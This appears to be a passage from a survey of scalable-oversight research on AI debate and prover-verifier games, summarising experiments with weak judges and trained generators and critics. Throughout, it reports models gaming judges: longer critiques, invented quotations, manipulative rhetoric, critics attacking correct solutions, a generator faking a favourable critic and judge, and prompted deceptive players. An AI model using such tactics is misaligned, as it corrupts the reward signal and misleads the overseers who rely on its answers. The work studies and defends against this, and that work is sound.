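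Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because most solutions were right, so even a judge that accepted every solution would have high accuracy. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.41.

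| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone, generator / judge | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
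| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points | 67% / 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two differences are not. Those two comparisons could have missed a true gain of up to about three to five points.

Where debate helped, it mainly led the judge to accept wrong answers less often. With Gemini, the judge accepted wrong solutions in 18.3% of all cases under consultancy and 8.3% under debate. The rate fell from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the larger Qwen pair. The rate of rejecting correct solutions changed by less than three percentage points. For training, it is more useful to reduce wrong acceptances, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

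On ARC-AGI-2, a one-sided explanation also made Opus 4.5 better at recognising right answers but more likely to accept wrong ones. When it saw only the solution, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of cases and wrongly accepted 16.0%. After the generator explained itself, wrong rejections fell to 2.5%, but wrong acceptances rose to 27.7%. Adding the critic reversed much of the rise in wrong acceptances while keeping the reduction in wrong rejections.

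One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The submitted program rejected requests only when s was below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. On its own, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then worked out the case n = 3 and s = 3, which neither debater had tried, saw that the sum must be at least 5 and rejected the program.

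Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals that followed, the judge's verdict stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases on the three pairings that gained from debate. For the larger Qwen pair, this halved the amount of text and cut the cost per problem from about six cents to two. In theory, extra rounds let a limited judge decide harder questions, but one round may be enough to settle a dispute over a short program. The result does not show what rebuttals might contribute during training.

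### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check.

Every generator was better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them, so this difference does not explain why only some pairings gained. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems classified 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. In the pairings that gained nothing, however, the critic's classification score was slightly below the judge's (gpt-oss) or only 0.7 points above it (the smaller Qwen pair).

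Their judges also stopped checking once a critic had spoken. In one case, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The critic raised this input, but the judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted the program with 0.99 confidence.

Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and neither held in the two that did not, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis supported by five pairings and say they cannot cleanly separate it from general differences in ability. The evidence on checking is weaker than the rest because Claude Opus labelled the judges' reasoning from transcripts, and no person tested how reliable its labels were.

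A follow-up on the larger Qwen pair supports the first condition. When the 122-billion-parameter model also served as judge, the macro-F1 for consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while debate stayed at about 0.84, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. A simpler prompt for the original judge, without instructions to distrust the generator's defence and build an independent check, cut the gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more robust estimate. With both changes, the remaining 1.9 points were not statistically significant. (Extra computation does not explain the gain, since a second independent consultant in place of the critic did not reliably help.)

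Debate therefore raised weaker and stronger judges to roughly the same level. In the pairings that gained, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of it, so an overseer could have obtained labels of similar quality by using the critic's verdicts directly. A judge is useful if the critic might be dishonest or make mistakes the judge can catch, but these critics had no incentive to be dishonest.

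The known answers used to score the judge can also be wrong. In earlier experiments by Elasky and colleagues on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, debate seemed to make the judge accept 90% of wrong solutions, compared with 30% when it saw the solution alone. They traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, which failed programs that did what the task asked. Their later review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. On such a benchmark, a judge can be marked wrong when a debate persuades it to accept a correct solution.

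### People and models with prior beliefs

In experiments with human and model judges, Carro and colleagues measured what the judges believed before they read a debate. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aviation, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. They recorded each participant's general belief about the subject and arranged the groups so that about half began with a correct belief and half with a mistaken one. Participants then chose between two specific statements, gave their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again.

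Each of the 507 participants took part in only one of five conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the group that read a debate and judged alone, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group.

These two groups started ten points apart, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. Guessing between two options gives 50%, and the debate group started below that, so a debate that only made people doubt their first answer could have produced about half of the gain. At the end, the groups were about nine points apart.

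Judgements made with high confidence after the debate were more often right. Among participants who judged alone or went on to discuss the debate in a group, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85, but only 27.6% of judgements reached that level. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further.

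Model judges gave mixed results. The figures below are for models that the researchers assigned no belief, with the human group for comparison.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
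| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined by a larger amount, though its decline was not significant at the 5% level. The small Gemma model went from fairly good to slightly worse than guessing.

Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate could help them little and might confuse them. To make them more like the human participants, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a correct or a mistaken general belief. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly. With Claude Sonnet 4, it strengthened the model's initial belief, raising accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with a correct belief and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with a mistaken one. But the instructions told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective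 and to change its mind for a strong enough reason, so a model that keeps its belief may only be following the first instruction.

The paper's title slightly oversimplifies the result by saying that humans correct their judgements through debate and weaker AI models do not. People who knew nothing about a subject gained from hearing both sides, while models that already knew the answer mostly did not. To find out whether people are better judges of an argument, researchers would need to test both on questions that are equally unfamiliar to them.

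### Rhetoric and human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) instructed one side to exploit weaknesses in human judgement, an instruction the debaters in the previous study did not receive. They used detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and both had access to the same evidence.

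In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style while the other side's speeches stayed unchanged. The manipulative side might repeat an early framing until it dominated the case, add length, use impressive jargon or rely on logical fallacies. Since this side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, Liu and colleagues could separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of being right.

Across 369 participants, the manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four styles had a significant effect by itself, but their estimated effects were similar in direction and size. Only 30% of participants correctly named the manipulating side, and they were less likely to vote for it (48%, versus 63% of the others).

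The estimate applies to rhetoric already screened for its effect on language models. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six models towards the manipulator and none away from it, and they rewrote the rest. A debater that used these styles by chance would probably have a smaller effect. But a debater trained against human verdicts would go through a similar selection, with far more attempts.

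They also report that participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is limited evidence that speaking first helps, because there were only four stories and the order of speakers was the same in every version of a story. The truthful side may have had the easier case in the two stories where it went first.

Even if lying is harder than refuting a lie, the study suggests that this advantage for the truth may be too small to outweigh the advantage that style can give a liar. In Carro and colleagues' human group, the final margin over guessing was under eight points. The tasks differ too much to compare the figures directly, but a style effect could offset much of a margin that small.

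### Letting the debaters agree

If weak judges are bad at settling arguments between strong models, one option is to have the models settle them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from mediation. Two consultants start with different answers. In each turn, they look for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. The judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

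Jiang and colleagues tested debate on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept only the questions that exactly one model in the pair initially answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debate condition, neither model in the pair could change its answer.

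| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better consultant alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of twelve combinations of questions, consultants and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of those ten. Debate did very badly. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%.

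The last row of the table shows that a judge who always followed the stronger consultant would have done better than one who read the discussion. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution did worse than showing the judge two separate opinions (56.5% against 59.3%). On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4 was initially right on 63.6% of the disputed questions, but the two models often persuaded each other of the wrong answer, and after the discussion the judges were right on only about 38%.

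The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted 605 of their 607 agreed answers. Jiang and colleagues consider this insensitivity to the judge a strength because a weak judge does little harm. But it also means that the judge did almost no supervising, much like the judge in Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' example who believes whatever the system chooses to argue. With stronger judges, which could make use of an open disagreement, debate was ahead by about three points.

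The choice of questions also favours agreement. Jiang and colleagues used the known answers to leave out questions that both consultants got wrong. In real use the answers would not be known, so these questions would remain, and some of the agreed answers would be wrong from the start.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow their instructions and reason reliably. They write that a dishonest model would defeat debate and disagreement resolution about equally. That seems too generous to disagreement resolution, because a debate still includes an opponent with a reason to object, while this judge would not have challenged two models that had agreed on a false answer.

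## Training a generator and a critic against each other

Debates between fixed models test the arguments that a model already tends to make, but training changes those arguments. A model rewarded for winning verdicts learns to repeat whatever won them, whether that was a sound objection or a bluff. A trained critic often has something to gain from a false objection, unlike the untrained critics that Elasky and colleagues tested.

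### Two early attempts

In a progress update from autumn 2023, Anthropic described training its model Claude 2 to debate the QuALITY story questions. Each debater wrote one argument for an assigned answer without seeing its opponent's argument, and its reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for its opponent's. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% in 50 training steps, while a judge that had the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so the gain may come more from training the judge, which prover-verifier games also rely on.

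In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while the debaters learned. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer speeches that left the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, more confident in the speaker's side. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points over the course of debate training, but did not improve when the model learned to persuade without an opponent.

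Rebuttals seemed to contribute little to this gain. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches by two opposing consultants who had not seen each other's. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, which suggests that they helped mainly by supplying evidence to a judge that could not read the story.

Both experiments assigned an answer to each debater, so one side always had to defend a wrong answer. They could therefore test whether a judge got better at choosing between answers, but not whether the model got better at finding the right one.

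### A generator that chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues tested this in their 2026 mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind. A single model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both roles under different prompts. The generator solves a problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the critic reads the solution and responds. Each player first reasons out of view of the opponent and the judge.

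The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model with frozen weights. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn at random, runs the debate once up to that turn and samples several versions of it. Only those versions affect the update, so roughly half of each batch trains the generator and half trains the critic.

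Critiques are limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, and a critic loses reward in proportion to any excess. Kenton and colleagues added this rule after preliminary runs in which the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. They now think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless some rule restricts the players. However, even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error to a weak judge.

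Kenton and colleagues compare debate with RLVR and with an RLAIF baseline, in which the judge sees the solution with no critique.

### Measuring a judge under pressure

A rising reward can mean that the generator is solving more problems or that it is fooling the judge more often. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compare the judge's verdicts with the known answers and summarise the result as a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

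MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose a generator submits 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct.

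| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Generator's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 63 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Fooled by the generator | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Fooled by the critic | 14 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The generator is equally good at mathematics in all three rows. Its reward rises if it fools the judge and falls if the critic fools the judge, but the MCC falls in both cases. Kenton and colleagues therefore measure reward hacking by the decline in the MCC during training.

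The MCC is an imperfect measure of hacking because it also depends on how many solutions are correct. If the reliable judge kept the same error rates while the generator improved from 70 correct solutions to 90, the MCC would drop from 0.77 to 0.62 without any hacking. A decline is stronger evidence of hacking when accuracy also falls, as it did in the RLAIF baseline.

### What debate gained

The MCC declined steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate, where accuracy on new problems also stayed close to its peak instead of falling.

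The peaks were close together, and the 45% of the gap that debate recovered is an estimate from only a few runs. The RLAIF peak pools three runs with different random seeds, the debate peak pools four with different word limits or prompts, and the RLVR peak comes from a single run. If debate's true peak were 73.69%, the lower end of its 95% interval, instead of 74.74%, and the other two peaks were exact, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than RLAIF, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

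Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than its higher peak, since a developer without known answers cannot tell when to stop training. Debate takes longer to reach that peak because they cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and because only half of each batch improves the solutions.

### What the players learned

One late solution from the baseline shows how difficult the judge's task was. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile, in order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, someone learns only that letter 8 is finished. The task is to find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

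The generator answered 2⁷ = 128, on the grounds that each of the first seven letters is either still in the pile or not. It treated letter 9 as always arriving after lunch and going first, but letter 9 may already be finished or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all possible piles gives 704.

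The submitted solution then described an imaginary critic who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the argument easy to follow. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

In debate, the generator no longer imitated the judge in this way, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out gaps in the reasoning, which often convinced the judge, and to quibble over wording, which seldom won a majority of the votes. The default prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because it was rewarded only for rejected solutions. A prompt to make the strongest case against every solution led to the same behaviour.

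A good critique could still be short. One problem was to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The generator derived a bound and gave the expression's value at that bound as its answer. The critic correctly objected, in fewer than 100 words, that no three positive numbers reach the bound. The judge agreed after a long calculation of its own, though it never found the correct minimum. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution was contradictory in its treatment of a special case, and the judge rejected the objection after working through the algebra.

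The judge's long calculation in the first of these debates points to a weakness in the design. The judge must rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, and a flawed argument can still reach the right number, so finding a faulty step does not show that the answer is wrong. The judge may have to solve the problem itself to be certain. In the theory of debate, one false step is enough to defeat the claimant. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this difference reduces the advantage that the theory predicts.

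To check whether the two players were still learning, they also matched each generator against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, and each critic against earlier and later generators. The generator seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic after about 25%. They found no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had worried about, although comparing checkpoints only 5% of the training run apart could miss a slow cycle.

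A less expected result was that the reward with RLVR was much higher on training problems than on new ones, while with a judge the difference was much smaller. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the gap widened a great deal with RLVR but only a little with a judge. Their explanation is that a trick that fools a judge works on almost any question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a few exploitable problems in a training set could teach a model to cheat on all the rest.

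### A weaker judge and a right of reply

In preliminary tests, the normal judge had gained nothing from an extra round in which the generator answers the critique. To find out when extra rounds help, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so it could seldom solve a problem alone. They then compared the solution on its own, the solution with a critique, and a longer debate that included the generator's answer. The MCC held up best in the longest version and worst with no critic, and accuracy followed the same order. When the generator could reply, it came close to the accuracy it had reached under the normal judge without replying.

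The transcripts are less reassuring than the accuracy figures. Facing the weakened judge, the critic regularly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. The generator responded with accusations and text in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it had seen both sides, so the two speakers' misleading arguments may have partly offset each other. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of extra rounds, but say that the generator and critic did not learn the behaviour the researchers had hoped for.

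### Players with instructions to mislead

In another test, the prompt told the generator to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it complied, though it sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. After about 20% of training it mostly ignored the instruction, and it eventually reached a peak accuracy similar to that of a normally prompted model, with or without a critic. The judge still stayed reliable for longer with debate than with the baseline.

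By contrast, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training when Kenton and colleagues also told it to cause wrong verdicts with the weakened judge. This lowered the judge's MCC, but the generator still became about as accurate as in an ordinary debate.

The contrast makes sense given the rewards. A generator told to be wrong can usually earn more by solving the problem, so training pushes against the instruction. A critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, correct or not, so training puts little pressure on it to stop attacking correct ones. Kenton and colleagues describe prompted misalignment as a mild test and leave learned misalignment for later work. A model with a lasting aim of its own might solve problems correctly during training only because that earns reward, and this experiment would not distinguish it from an honest model.

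### The critic's difficulty in getting through

Debate levelled off below RLVR, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why. The critic's reward had stopped rising early, so they tested whether the critic could do better by freezing the generator and training only the critic, this time using the known answers.

The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when its reward depended on its own classifications, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. A critic can therefore learn to recognize correct solutions without learning to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too reluctant to abandon its first impression. Bringing the judge to the right verdict is also harder than the critic's usual task, because it includes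 defending correct solutions.

Other ways of protecting the judge did not work. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one sped up hacking, because its choice depended on things other than correctness. Making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, perhaps because following the format took effort away from the mathematics, and accuracy then fell quickly. In preliminary debates, allowing draws or using a frozen outside model as the critic did no better than RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues conclude from the frozen critic result that the critic has to learn alongside the generator.

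The experiment covers only mathematics problems with definite answers. The judge and policy come from the same family of models, so the policy's reasoning may be easier for the judge to follow than a much more capable system's reasoning would be for a person.

### A critic that learned to condemn everything

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment from July 2026, in which another group got a more troubling result. The generator and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition questions. The experiment used two debate formats. The critic responds once in the shorter format, and the longer one adds a reply from the generator and a closing statement from the critic.

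The generator's accuracy on new problems rose in every run, including the baseline with no critic. With the Llama judge, both debate formats ended up between the baseline and RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. After about 50 steps of the longer format, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotional language. In the longer format, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the closing statement, when the generator could no longer reply. With a copy of the Qwen model as judge, the same thing happened more gradually and less severely.

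A generator can still improve under a judge like this, partly because the training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the average. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these figures to 20% and 5%. A correct solution will now usually be rejected, but it still earns 0.15 more on average than a wrong one, compared with 0.50 more before. The training signal is weaker but still favors correct solutions. If the critic drove both figures to zero, the generator would learn nothing, because every attempt would earn the same reward.

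Judge accuracy and generator accuracy are therefore separate results. A developer who only wants good solutions might tolerate an unfair critic for a while, but one who also wants to use the critic or the judge after training would have a critic that makes false claims and a judge that accepts them.

The researchers present the rise in accuracy as an early sign that the method may work and caution against drawing strong conclusions from it. They plotted a single random seed and had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the baseline. The baseline also kept improving throughout the run, so the experiment could not show whether a critic would prevent the kind of collapse Kenton and colleagues saw.

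### Why the results differ

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the policy |
| Length of a critique | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, roughly 500 to 600 words |
| Last speaker | Critic, or generator in the longer format | Critic |
| Judge's accuracy in debate | Stable for most of training | Fell as it rejected correct solutions |
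| Generator's accuracy in debate | Rose and then held | Rose |

The Qwen researchers blame two features of their rules. The critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects a solution, so it has no reason to be honest, and it always speaks last. The main debates in the Gemini experiment also had both features, but the judge remained reliable there, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

The evidence for word limits is stronger. Like the Qwen researchers, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic win nearly every debate in their preliminary runs, which had no word limit. The strength of the judge probably matters too. Invented quotations easily swayed the weakened Gemini judge even with a word limit, and giving the generator the last word did help in that case. Turn order may therefore matter a good deal when the judge does not check the mathematics, but little when it does.

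Kenton and colleagues also point to the choice of problems. They think the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and that this led the other group to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. This is conjecture, but easy problems could plausibly corrupt a critic. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 5% of its debates. Almost all the reward still available to it would come from attacking correct solutions. When the generator fails on a quarter of its problems, as in the Gemini experiment, honest criticism is rewarded more often.

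Suitable problems are hard to find because they must be difficult for the model and still have reliable answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* lists several datasets that were too easy for its models, including ZebraLogic and HumanEval+, and several others abandoned because too many recorded answers were wrong.

No experiment has yet changed these features one at a time while keeping everything else the same. The two groups also used different training methods for different lengths of time, so the comparison gives reasons to suspect long critiques and weak judges but does not measure the effect of either.

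### Selecting arguments instead of training

In a training run, the effects of the debate rules are hard to separate from those of many technical settings. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, tried to separate them in 2026 by leaving the models unchanged and selecting from their outputs. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged each transcript with a one-word verdict, and the group used the probability the judge gave to "yes" as the generator's score.

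In best-of-N selection, a player draws n samples and keeps the one that scores highest. If N items are in order from the lowest score to the highest, the probability of keeping the item in position k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above k, and the second subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below k. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the highest-scoring solution has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a single draw. The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed, to favour the critiques that hurt the generator most. Each solution then gets its average score under this selection of critiques, and the generator uses these averages to select among its solutions. The group could apply more pressure to the generator or the critic alone by raising n for that player.

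The 28 test problems came from three sources: programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in the formal language Lean. Without a critic, more selection made the generator win more often on the programming tasks but made it less accurate. On the puzzles, more selection raised accuracy by 20 points. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy on the programming tasks and also helped on the theorems. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming tasks and the puzzles but lowered it on the theorems, where extra time for private reasoning helped more than a debate.

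Nearly all the gain came from an ordinary critique, and making the critic stronger by selection added no significant gain in any of the three domains. A follow-up analysis posted under the report found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while selecting the most damaging critique helped only on programming tasks with a rebuttal. The group does not conclude that a stronger critic is useless, because its estimates get noisier as selection becomes stricter, and the generator may not have been under enough pressure for a stronger critic to make a difference.

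One of its examples shows that a critique can sharply lower the generator's score without being correct. The program must calculate the average number of moves a random walker needs to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. Claude had guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) from the single example in the question. One critic tried several small cases, wrongly concluded that the formula fitted all of them, and left the generator with a score of 0.59. Another critic took the case of two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and said the true average is 4. The true average is 5, but this critique brought the score down to zero.

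The winning critic was right that the formula fails in this case, but its number was wrong. The true average is 5, since the walker needs one move to reach the first tip and four more on average to reach the other. The judge answered in one word, so it could not check the number. The error did no harm in this debate, but a critic trained on such verdicts would learn that it can win by stating a number confidently.

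Arcadia Alignment seems to disagree with Kenton and colleagues about the value of training the critic. A fixed critic was sufficient in Arcadia Alignment's selection experiment, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary Gemini runs a frozen critic was no better than none. The results may differ because selection can only choose among solutions that Claude would have written anyway, one problem at a time, whereas a generator in training can discover a trick that defeats a frozen critic and then use it on every problem. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation of its method and plans to compare its results with full training runs.

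## Prover-verifier games and the training of checkable answers

In most debate training the judge's weights are fixed, so a trick that fools it once will keep fooling it. A prover-verifier game trains the judge too. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including some that the prover wrote to mislead it. Unlike in debate, no opponent argues against the prover. The goal is for the prover to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify by reading them.

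*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover-verifier game. Irving and colleagues had expected an opponent to make a judge's verdicts robust. Anil and colleagues were more interested in whether training could produce a method of proof that works even when the prover has an incentive to deceive.

### Completeness and soundness

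A method of proof needs two properties. It is complete if the verifier accepts the correct solutions of a cooperative prover, and sound if no prover can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, define them as follows:

completeness: for every x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1

soundness: for every x and every π′, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0 then v(x, π′(x)) = 0

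Here x is a problem and π(x) is the prover's solution. The function c is 1 if a solution has the right answer and 0 if not, and v is the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. The second prover, π′, can be any model from the same family as the first, no matter how dishonest. A verifier can be sound by rejecting every solution, but it would then be useless, and accepting every solution would offer no protection against wrong answers.

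Neural networks will not meet these conditions perfectly, so the definitions have to allow for errors. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, call a proof system valid if the verifier rejects a true claim with probability at most ε₁ and, whatever the prover does, accepts a false one with probability at most ε₂, where ε₁ + ε₂ < 1. The verifier then accepts every true claim more often than any false one. A verifier that decides by tossing a fair coin does not qualify, because its two error probabilities add up to 1.

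### Why the verifier has to commit first

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) chooses its best reply. The leader takes this reply into account when it commits. In a prover-verifier game, the strategies are how the two networks behave after training, so the verifier can lead even though the prover sends its message first in each round.

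Suppose the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The verifier can look at only one small part of the image. The prover sees all of it, and its reward rises with the verifier's confidence that the answer is yes. If the verifier chooses its strategy first, it can commit to looking wherever the prover points and saying yes only if it finds a blue plus there. The prover then does best by pointing to the plus if there is one, and has no way to convince the verifier if there isn't.

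If the prover leads, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. In the game of Anil and colleagues, the prover's loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus, and half of the images do. With uninformative messages, the verifier answers 0.5 every time, and the prover's average loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If the messages let the verifier answer 0.99 when there is a plus and 0.01 when there is not, the average loss is (0.01 + 4.61) / 2 = 2.31. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood the zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people cannot work out what is true.

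If both players choose their strategies at the same time, the useful method of proof is an equilibrium. But the prover sending noise and the verifier ignoring it is also an equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders in which the players could choose their strategies and see the problem. Only the two orders in which the verifier commits to its strategy first guarantee that every equilibrium is complete and sound.

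They then trained small networks on the blue plus problem, using grids of 10 by 10 pixels. The prover learned to send the position of the plus. When the grid had no plus, the prover sent the position of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it.

The verifier could have reached high accuracy during training by recognising some habit that gives the prover away, without checking anything. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it. Its precision, the share of its "yes" verdicts that are right, was 1.0 against a prover with further training and 0.99 against messages that an optimiser had adjusted directly. A verifier trained with an always cooperative prover had a precision of 0 against both attacks.

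### The training loop at OpenAI

Three years later, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried the game with language models from the GPT-4 family, using grade-school math word problems. They measured a model's size by its pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in its initial training. The verifiers ranged from a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute to the same amount, and the main results come from a verifier with about a thousandth.

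They divided the problems into one half for training the verifier and another for training the prover. Each round then had three steps.

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, from a mixture with equal numbers of both. It learns from comparisons, like the reward model in RLHF, but the known answer determines which solution is better.
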